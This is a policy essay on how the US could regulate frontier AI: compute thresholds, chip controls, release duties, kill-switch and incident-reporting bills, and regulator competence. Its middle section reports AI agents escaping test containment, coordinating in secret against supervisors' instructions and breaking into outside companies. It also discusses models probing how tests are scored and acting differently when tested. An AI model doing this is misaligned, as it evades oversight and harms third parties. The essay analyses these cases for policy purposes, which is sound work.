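Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with ten times the threshold amount of computation, and the computation needed to reach that capability falls by a factor of r each year. The requirement will drop below the threshold after log(10) ÷ log(r) years. That is about 2.1 years if the requirement falls threefold each year, 1.3 years if it falls sixfold, and 0.8 years, or about ten months, if it falls sixteenfold.

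Those three rates are assumptions that cover a wide range because the real rate is hard to measure. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was trained with an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 operations. A new version of China's DeepSeek-R1, released three months later, got almost the same score with about an eighth as many. If the computation needed kept falling at that pace, it would fall several thousandfold in a year, which can't be right. The comparison is unreliable because the estimates are rough, Anthropic may have used more computation than it needed, and DeepSeek may have learned from other companies' models. Learning from another model, called distillation, is also a problem for a compute threshold, which counts the computation used to train the new model but not the computation used to train the model it learned from.

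The threshold of 10^26 operations in the FRONTIER Act and similar bills is already too high to cover the leading open models. Most of those for which Epoch has an estimate used between 4 and 6 × 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the threshold. No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 was thought to have crossed it, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The Act would therefore not cover these models even if their developers moved to California. It might not have covered GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, either. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25 operations, but labels that figure speculative.

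Congress could set a lower threshold, but one low enough to cover today's best open models would also cover the original GPT-4 of 2023, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train and is far less capable. The regulator would then spend much of its time on models that nobody considers dangerous.

Revenue tests can also miss these developers. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out, yet its developer, Z.ai, earned only $105 million in 2025. That is about a fifth of the minimum revenue for the AI Kill Switch Act to cover a system, though investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July 2026.

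A high threshold can still provide a warning. If new capabilities usually appear first in the models trained with the most computation, a regulator that tests those models will learn what smaller ones may soon be able to do.

### Why these tests miss biological design tools

Biological design tools take less computation to train than the leading chatbots because they need to be good at only one subject. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each unit of data. Even a large tool, with 40 billion parameters and trained on 10 trillion letters of DNA, would need about 6 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^24 operations. That is about a fortieth of the usual threshold, and many tools are much smaller.

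Universities and research institutes build many of these tools and give them away, so a revenue test does not cover them either. The AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria, for example, came from Stanford University and the nonprofit Arc Institute.

Biden's 2023 order partly dealt with this problem by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. A low threshold for one type of model covers more design tools without burdening ordinary software companies. But it also covers harmless tools, such as one that designs enzymes for detergents, and like any other threshold it becomes less useful over time. A regulator could look at the training data instead, because a tool trained without data on viruses that infect humans is probably less useful for redesigning them.

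### Rules based on capability or on the developer

A rule based on capability avoids this decay because it covers any model that shows dangerous skills in tests, however little computation went into training it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by Chinese and foreign experts, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no computation threshold. A US body that did the same would need good tests for each type of harm, including biological harm, and staff to keep the tests up to date. It would also have to choose which models to test, since it couldn't examine every small model people upload.

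Another option is to regulate the developer instead of the model. Once a company spent more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI development, a regulator would supervise everything it built, including small and unreleased models, and its defences against theft. The company could not avoid supervision by training a model just below a compute threshold. For instance, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the usual threshold, but a rule for large developers would cover it. The FRONTIER Act partly takes this approach. Its upper tiers depend on spending, but it covers a company only if the company trains a model above the compute threshold.

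To oversee AI companies much as bank regulators oversee banks, a US agency would need permanent supervisors with access to each company's accounts and engineers. This approach is well suited to regulating closed models and preventing theft. It would miss a university that publishes a design tool, or a small company that learned to match the leaders cheaply.

### Chips and cloud computing

Controls on chips can affect developers whom American law can't otherwise reach. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published models, but only if they are applied at the right points in the supply chain.

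In November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened these controls to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they are barred from buying. Sales to data centres that rent out computing power will face scrutiny under the rule (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Suppliers will need permission to sell to a data centre that lets Chinese companies use more than the equivalent of about 330 advanced Nvidia chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. They will also need licences for sales to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, where Commerce sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted.

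If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 330 of them would perform about 5 × 10^24 in a year, which is about enough to train a leading open model. A developer could therefore stay under the limit and still build one. But training would take a year, when the lag is only a few months, and would leave no chips for experiments or for serving customers. Chip controls can slow competitors and prolong a lag, but they can't withdraw a model that already exists and can do little about small design tools.

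The Commerce Department issued this rule under its existing powers, so chip controls don't require a new agency, but they do need people who can check what happens to the chips after the sale. Belfield describes a proposal for an auditor to send coded challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn that the chip was in use without seeing what it was computing.

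### Duties at the point of release

Duties on the developers of open-weight models have to apply before publication. Tech Policy Press considers a ban on open models a terrible idea but wants their developers to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. A law could require developers to test a model with its safeguards removed, because users can remove them, and to offer it as a closed service for some months before publishing the parameters. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai took similar precautions, though no American law required them. It carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3's parameters in August.

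The US body would need the power to delay publication and the ability to test quickly. It would also need solid evidence of danger, because a developer might argue in court that publishing parameters is protected speech. Just Security's objection applies here too, since a long delay for American models would give users a reason to choose Chinese ones. A short delay for the few models that fail a serious test would give them much less reason to switch.

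### Agreements with other states

The Chinese government can do more about Chinese models than any American agency can, and it may soon restrict their export. On 16 October 2026, it proposed requiring an export licence for the parameters of China's most advanced models. As ChinaTalk explains, the draft covers models trained with at least 10^26 operations, models with at least 2 trillion parameters, and models that rank among the world's top ten in public evaluations. Four Chinese models already exceed the parameter threshold, which makes it a better test for Chinese models than the computation threshold.

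Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), but the licensing rule was still a proposal in early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) notes that the rule would exempt technology that is already public. Developers therefore have a reason to publish large models before it takes effect. The rule would also let foreigners use some Chinese AI services over the internet, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). That is much less worrying, because the developer can still cut off a dangerous user. Some companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its newest flagship model without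 its parameters and that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of another model.

But Beijing would grant licences for its own reasons, including protecting Chinese intellectual property, and might approve a model Americans considered dangerous. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could set a common standard for which models are too dangerous to publish. Britain and the United States have shown that joint testing can be fast. They published their results on Kimi K3 a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the parameters, although neither government had the power to stop that release.

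Belfield would press countries to join such an agreement by denying advanced chips to any state without a certified system of regulation, and he accepts that building these institutions could take decades. The United States would need a body that can exchange test results with foreign governments and show that American companies meet the same standard. The country could not credibly promise that today, because no federal law requires an American developer to test an open-weight model before publishing it.

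## Loss of control and cyberattacks by AI agents

US regulators can most easily exercise authority over unreleased closed models made by American companies, but these are also the models they have the most difficulty learning about. The government has several chances to catch a biological attacker, but an AI agent that acts outside its limits can start causing harm on the developer's own computers, long before release and without a criminal user. The developer's employees are the first people who could notice, and the company may not want anyone else to know.

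Most controls on misuse therefore do little here. Approval at release comes too late, account monitoring covers only customers, and a prosecutor would struggle to find anyone who intended the damage. Developers are also giving their models more work in-house. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) called it a "live possibility" that AI would soon automate much of AI research and engineering. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A model with that access could do damage before it has any customers.

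### What outsiders could have known, and when

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and announced this the next day. It blamed a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

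The scale became clear only in late August, when METR published an independent investigation. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their coordination and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. According to Axios, the agents were looking for answers to their assignment, while METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

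A duty to report incidents would not have alerted the government before 20 July, because OpenAI didn't know about the attack either. But Hugging Face knew by 16 July that somebody had attacked it. An agency that took reports from victims could have asked every large developer to check its logs, and might have found the source a few days sooner. An evaluator working inside OpenAI might have noticed hundreds of agents behaving strangely, though OpenAI's own staff had the same chance and didn't. The best time to intervene was before the test began, when an inspector could have checked whether the agents had a way out.

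On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The disclosure may have come more than three months after the first of these tests, although it is unclear when Anthropic realised what had happened. OpenAI's announcement nine days earlier may have prompted Anthropic to check its records, as companies often do after a competitor's accident, but the timing may also be a coincidence. A regulator could require every developer to review its past tests whenever one of them reports a serious incident. The progressive news site Common Dreams (2026) also lists Meta among the companies whose models have broken the companies' own safeguards.

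### Would the AI Kill Switch Act have applied?

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917, the bill that would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the break-in. But the copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) that Lieu posted has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before the announcement, which probably explains why the bill fits the case so badly.

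The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
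- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The break-in resembles the last two. However, an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it or provoking it to misbehave, and under the bill it must take place in a controlled environment. Homeland Security could argue that the exercise stopped being red-teaming when the agents escaped. OpenAI could reply that it was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. A court might side with the government, since it is hard to see breaking into another company as part of a test, but the department could not count on that. The bill lets the department redefine by rule which companies and systems are covered, but not what counts as an incident.

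The bill may also fail to cover the models involved. Broadband Breakfast reads it as applying only to systems that a company offers to others, but the text is ambiguous. That condition is in the definition of a covered company, while the definition of a covered system mentions only computing power worth more than $100 million. The government could therefore argue that OpenAI is a covered company because of the models it sells, and that the bill then also covers its costly unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast's reading is at least as natural, because a covered company must offer, and earn its revenue from, "such technology".

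That revenue test creates another gap. A company must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If each model counts as a separate technology, one that goes on sale in February 2027 cannot qualify before January 2028, and by then the company may have replaced it. Under that reading, GPT-5.6, which reached its first outside partners in June 2026, would have failed the test in July no matter how many customers were using it. Homeland Security could close this gap by rule, and would have to issue its first update within 90 days of the bill's passage.

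Even if the bill had applied, it would have done little to stop the attack. A company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August, three weeks after the attack ended. The emergency power can also be used only after an incident has happened, although the department's standing rules could require companies to be able to slow or restrict a system when there is evidence of a credible risk. The bill would be more useful after an attack, because a company under an emergency order would have to preserve the model and its records, and officials could inspect the site to check that it had complied.

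Congress could fix the worst problem with one sentence saying that a test ends when a system reaches computers the developer has no permission to use. Companies could still provoke dangerous behaviour in a sealed environment, which they need to do, and the law would cover cases in which a system gets out of it.

### Reporting what happens inside

In June, before the break-in, Moran also introduced a separate reporting bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which handles tests more carefully. It excludes evasive behaviour only if an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour was the sole cause, the model was not in production, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. OpenAI's test prompted the models to hack, but nothing suggests that it was designed to make them escape and attack another company, so the break-in would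 probably have been reportable.

Developers would have seven days to report to the Commerce Department, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act. They would also have to report near misses in which only luck or someone else's action prevented serious harm. These reports would be valuable because near misses are more common than disasters and reveal many of the same faults. The department would use models' capabilities to decide which ones the bill covers, with no revenue test, so it could include unreleased models.

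In return for this openness, no government could use a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except for breaking the reporting law. Officials could still use the information to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, and could punish the underlying conduct if they proved it with independent evidence. A company is more likely to describe its mistakes fully if the description can't be used against it. But if a report revealed a badly built test environment, the department could act only to "prevent" a risk, not to "regulate" the developer, and lawyers could argue for years about which of the two a given action did.

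Incident reports also reveal little about gradual changes, such as a company handing over more and more of its research to AI. Moran's bill would partly cover this by requiring developers to report evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly accelerate AI research, if they believe the consequences for security could be serious. Apollo Research wants the government to receive reports on how much of the development process companies have automated, according to the blogger thezvi in *Being Against Handoverism*. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP).

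### Evaluators who work inside the company

An evaluator inside an AI company doesn't have to wait for the company to report anything. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that developers host "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has committed to this on its own and has begun working with some evaluators. Amodei now wants a law requiring every frontier company to do the same.

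Evaluators are usually compared to bank supervisors, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the comparison fails because bank supervisors have serious government penalties behind them. A company that invites an evaluator in can also ask it to leave, and the evaluator can usually only complain, if the contract allows it. This is a strong objection to the voluntary arrangement, but it supports the legal requirement that Amodei now proposes, as long as a public body receives the evaluators' findings and can act on them.

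The laboratories have also given evaluators less access than promised. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* praises them for letting evaluators in, but says they have not given full employee-like access because they want to protect their intellectual property. A federal agency would face the same resistance, though the threat of prosecuting inspectors who leak trade secrets might reassure companies somewhat.

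Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that Anthropic's investors, founders and friends have funded much of the AI safety field, so "independent" evaluators would give people close to the company power over its competitors. Hot Air is a partisan site and uses this to justify cynicism about the whole plan, but the conflict of interest deserves serious attention in a small field where people move between the same few employers. A regulator could assign evaluators instead of letting companies choose them, and bar anyone with recent financial ties to a developer.

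Another way to give evaluators authority is a self-regulatory organisation, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in the summer. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), the proposal is modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine and expel its members, and a government commission supervises it. An AI equivalent would still need an agency to supervise it.

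### Amodei's November proposals

Amodei's essay of 30 November covers the period before release more fully than most of the pending bills. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The FRONTIER Act also lets the Commerce Secretary stop internal use, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk, which is a much higher bar than Amodei's.

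Amodei also proposes what he calls a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. A company could not use a much more capable model to develop its next frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study a model before it helped build its successors.

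Suppose a company needs 120 days to develop a new model with its existing AI, and the new model would then double the speed of research. Without a wait, the following model would take 60 days. If the company had to wait 60 days before using the new model, it would do half the work at the old speed during the wait and the other half in 30 days, for a total of 90. If the new model instead made research ten times as fast, the following model would take 12 days without a wait and 66 with one. The wait slows development most in the runaway case that Amodei fears, because no generation can take much less time than the wait. But even with the wait, development in that case would go almost twice as fast as before.

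This supports one criticism of the plan. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the waiting periods were "too fast" and that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Anthropic's own rule is weaker still, with a waiting period of only 14 days for new models, according to Reuters as cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. In the tenfold example, that would let the company develop its next model in about 25 days.

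Finally, Amodei would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency such as CAISI would set the thresholds, and he doesn't suggest what they should be. He rejects caps on computing power and a general pause, which he thinks would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first. He also wants the federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and to leave developers liable for harm.

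Anthropic has already taken some of these steps. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. These actions are better evidence of sincerity than an essay, because the delay is expensive. But Amodei describes them as experiments, and the company can drop them at any time.

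#### Too far or not far enough

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks the regulator is the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects large laboratories to write rules that keep out competitors. The June export order against Anthropic lends some support to his first complaint, because officials acted without a published standard. That is a good reason to require written findings, deadlines and appeals, which a statute can provide.

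Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a few delays could also use up much of their lead. He proposes slowing China down with tighter controls on chips and remote computing. If China gets around those controls, the delays would erode more of the lead.

Other critics doubt that Anthropic means it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, called it "a very good essay" but pointed out that the company has promoted only one federal bill, its own draft. That draft would preempt some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm is imminent. Both provisions contradict the essay. Amodei says he will make legislation one of his top priorities. As Bullock suggests, the next Congress can easily test this by writing the bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to endorse it.

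### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar consider slowing down inadequate. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, citing the attack on Hugging Face. It would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules, then permanently forbid anyone to build superintelligent AI. Sanders and Casar write in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including development, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person up to 20 years in prison.

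This proposal regulates developers' internal work more than any other federal proposal, because it makes building a system illegal even if nobody releases it. Its weakness is its definition of superintelligence, which includes any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Current models already outscore experts on many written tests, so a strict official could apply the ban to products on sale today, while a lenient one could put off applying it indefinitely. The alternative definition covers a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, which nobody could fully test for safely. Because violators could face 20 years in prison, courts would probably demand a more precise definition.

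The sponsors could reply that a vague ban is still safer than permission to continue. Sanders says that when you are racing towards a cliff, "you hit the brakes". Whether he is right depends on how close the danger is, and the lack of measurements that weakens the ban also means opponents can't show that the danger is distant.

### California's plan

California may act sooner than Congress. In the autumn, its outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended powers to order an emergency shutdown, place major developers under continuous independent evaluation, and cap the computing power they devote to AI research run by AI. The recommendations are not yet law, and the legislature returns on 7 December. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the developers could not move all their researchers out of the state quickly enough to avoid the rules.

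Unlike Amodei's thresholds, a cap on computing power limits something an inspector can measure. The company would have to record how much of its computing power its AI agents use for research, and an auditor could compare those records with the chips' activity. The agents could still become more productive within the cap, so it would limit only one cause of rapid progress.

State powers would reduce the need for a federal agency if most frontier laboratories stayed in California, but they would leave the federal government with nothing better than the tools it improvised in June. Ramzanali and Lenhart call the use of export law against Anthropic one of several "patches on deadline" and conclude that Congress should create a new expert agency whose duties would also cover competition and data protection. The incidents of 2026 support the emergency power they want but have little bearing on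 whether the same agency should also regulate competition.

### Licensing what nobody can measure

To approve a model before training or internal use, the regulator must judge whether it is safe, but no accepted test can certify that a model is aligned. Part of the difficulty is that tests can miss rare behavior. If testers run 3,000 independent trials and never see an attempt to escape, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A company that gives its agents a million tasks a day could still see up to about 1,000 attempts daily.

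Even that calculation is valid only if the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. A model may behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested, for example because its training rewarded good behaviour in similar situations. More trials don't solve this problem, because they only measure the model's behaviour in tests more precisely.

Suppose that, before testing, a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned. Let q be the chance that a misaligned model passes the test, and assume that an aligned one always passes. After a pass, the chance of misalignment is

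0.1q ÷ (0.1q + 0.9).

This falls to 2.2% if q is 20%, which makes the test worth running, but only to 9.1% if q is 90%. The regulator doesn't know q, and q probably rises as models get better at recognising tests, so a pass may be least informative for the models that worry people most.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, is sceptical of relying on safety cases, which are developers' arguments, with evidence, that their models will not cause harm or escape control. Westover thinks nobody currently knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The cases would therefore rest on unprincipled judgements, and commercial pressure would push assessors to accept them. Companies would then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

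His colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describe a related scheme in *How to pace the US frontier*. The government would limit each company's assessed risk, for instance to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. The paper calls this ideal if done well but not very robust, because the assessments are subjective. Precision would matter because a 1% monthly risk adds up to 11.4% over a year, yet an assessor who was wrong by a factor of ten in either direction could easily sound just as reasonable as one who was right.

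Westover makes a good argument against a licence that certifies alignment, but it is much weaker against rules on evidence, reporting and containment, which don't require anyone to know what a model would do if it escaped. An agency can require a developer to keep complete records of its agents' actions, report escapes, and run risky tests on computers with no route to the internet, then send inspectors to check that no route exists. Both OpenAI's break-in and Anthropic's three breaches began in test environments that failed to contain the models, and an inspector could have looked for such faults without settling any question about alignment. Security rules also address Westover's first worry, that thieves could steal a company's methods even if it never deployed a dangerous model.

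Containment rules have drawbacks. Sealed environments make tests less realistic and slow research down, and useful agents eventually need access to the outside world. The rules could also become less reliable as models improve, because an agent that is better than human testers at finding flaws may escape from an environment that they couldn't. An inspector would therefore need the right to use the developer's newest model to attack the developer's own defences, and enough expertise to keep the model from escaping during that test as well.

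## Whether a new agency would be competent and independent

A regulator might fail because it couldn't hire the people it needs. Anyone who can safely use a developer's newest model to attack that developer's own defences could probably earn several times a government salary working for the developer. The regulator could also fail in three other ways, and a reform that prevents one failure often makes another more likely.

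| Failure | What happens | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Staff cannot judge what they are supposed to check | Outsiders find serious faults that the agency missed; posts stay empty; deadlines pass |
| Capture | The agency puts the companies it regulates ahead of the public | Managers overrule their own experts in a company's favour; penalties are rare even after clear violations |
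| Political misuse | Politicians use the agency to reward friends or punish enemies, or stop it from acting | Similar companies get different treatment without stated reasons; officials lose their jobs after unwelcome findings |
| Excessive caution | The agency blocks or delays products whose benefits exceed their risks | Long waits and few approvals, while other countries use the same product safely |

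Much of the evidence about whether an agency is independent is ambiguous. If an agency never fines anybody, it may be serving the industry it regulates, or the companies may be obeying the law. Records of what the staff advised and who overruled them are more revealing, but they usually become public only after a disaster.

### Nuclear reactors

Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Critics thought promotion was weakening safety, so Congress split the two jobs and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's safety record is good. The worst accident at an American commercial reactor, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, released little radiation, and most studies have found no detectable effect on the health of people nearby.

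The first two reactors to go from application to operation under the NRC, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. Every reactor that opened before them had first applied to the NRC's predecessor. Critics treat this record as proof of excessive caution, but the NRC licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, and utilities finished only the two at Vogtle. Cheap natural gas and high construction costs explain much of the difference. The NRC's rules probably contributed to those costs, so the number of licences doesn't fully exonerate the agency.

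The NRC has also been too lenient. In late 2001, its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year for an inspection, but the NRC let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money.

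The same agency can be too strict with new projects and too lenient with existing ones. Refusing to approve an unbuilt reactor upsets few people, while closing a working one costs its owner money every day. An AI regulator would probably find it easier to delay a newcomer's first model than to suspend one that thousands of businesses already use.

The comparison with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has limits. A reactor design lasts for decades, so the NRC can spend years reviewing it, but a frontier model may be obsolete before such a review ends. The NRC can also rely on established physics, while nobody has an equivalent theory of how a model will behave.

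### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do all of this work itself.

Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn of the full change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Investigators for a House committee found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's experts after Boeing objected, and that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had kept important information from it. In 2021, Boeing admitted that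 two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software.

The managers' decisions look like regulatory capture. The FAA had also delegated so much work that its own engineers no longer knew enough about the software to ask the right questions, and replacing the managers would not have fixed that. In 2020, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act for it.

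Under the FRONTIER Act, outside companies would do the evaluations, whereas Boeing's certifiers were its own employees, so the Act has a better starting point. Delegation in aviation also has a better record than the 737 MAX suggests. American airlines went almost 16 years, from 2009 to 2025, without a major passenger crash. However, aviation regulators learned from decades of accidents that were terrible but limited in scale, and an AI regulator can't count on learning about catastrophes that way.

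### Delay and harm at the FDA

In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she thought the safety data was inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Congress then gave the FDA more power, and over the following decades critics complained that patients were dying while they waited for drugs already available abroad. Officials are more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one, because the people who died waiting are hard to identify.

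In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. The agency hired more reviewers, and approvals became much faster. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from quicker access and lost at most 56,000 from drugs that the companies later withdrew as unsafe, a net gain of at least 84,000 years.

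The deadlines may have made drug reviews less safe. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter et al., 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to cause safety problems later. A 30-day limit on reviewing AI models could have the same effect.

A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, while a dangerous model could kill people who have never used AI, so a longer delay may be justified for models than for drugs. If a new model would bring its users $10 billion of benefits a month, a three-month review would cost them $30 billion. If the feared catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, that review would have to reduce its probability by at least three percentage points to be worthwhile, and a one-month review by at least one. The FDA can base such judgements on clinical trials with thousands of patients, but an AI regulator would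 mostly have to guess the probabilities.

### Chemical plants and an expired law

In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to make high-risk chemical plants protect themselves against terrorists. The department issued rules the next year. Almost five years later, it had not approved any plant's security plan and, according to an internal memo, had unqualified staff and poor training. The programme improved, and by 2023 it oversaw about 3,200 sites.

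Congress had never made the programme permanent, and its legal authority lapsed on 28 July 2023. Three days earlier the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul objected to passing the extension without a full debate, and the Senate left for its summer break. Homeland Security could no longer compel inspections or check workers at the plants against its list of suspected terrorists. Two years later, Congress still had not restored the programme.

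The programme lapsed because its law had an expiry date and a single senator could prevent a quick renewal, not because of any of the four failures. The House Science Committee's text of H.R. 9363, the bill that would put CAISI into law, has the same weakness, since it would end the centre five years after the bill passes. An expiry date helps Congress get rid of a useless agency, but it could also end one just as it becomes competent. Congress could instead require a public review after five years and let the agency continue unless Congress votes to close it.

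The lapse of an AI law might do more harm than the lapse of this one did. Chemical plants still had to obey environmental and workplace safety rules, and many had already paid for fences and cameras. A frontier developer would have few other federal safety rules to obey and could stop its costly monitoring within days.

### CAISI's money and staff

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan spread over two years, which brings its annual working budget to about $15 million. That is very little for a centre meant to follow an industry in which a single training run can cost more than $100 million.

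IFP estimated that a minimal CAISI would need $26 million a year, and one able to do everything in the Trump administration's AI plan would need $84 million. The White House asked for $27 million for 2027, and H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year. Only the June discussion draft, at $100 million a year, would cover the larger sum. Representative Obernolte told a House hearing in July that CAISI would eventually need close to $100 million. IFP's estimates are for a centre that tests models and advises the government, so a regulator that also had to inspect companies and defend its orders in court would need more.

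Pay is harder to fix. The ordinary federal pay scale in Washington topped out at $195,200 in 2025, and IFP estimates that a technical employee on that salary costs about $350,000 in total. At that rate, $100 million would employ about 285 people if CAISI bought no computing power. If each person earned $1 million, with the same overheads, the money would employ about 87. Some leading researchers at AI companies earn several times that salary.

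H.R. 9363 would let CAISI pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president earns, which is less than $300,000. That should help it recruit people who want to serve for a year or two, but not people whose main concern is money. Congress has exempted the Securities and Exchange Commission and the main bank regulators from the ordinary pay scale, and could do the same for a larger AI staff in a new or existing agency.

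CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026, four days after he started, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a report that officials had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. His successor resigned after three months, and the head of NIST has been running the centre as well.

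People can reasonably worry about a former Anthropic employee judging Anthropic's models. But a rule requiring every official to sell shares and stay out of decisions about recent employers would address that worry, and it would apply equally to people from OpenAI or Google. Dismissing one person without such a rule looks more like political misuse, especially when the administration was already quarrelling with Anthropic.

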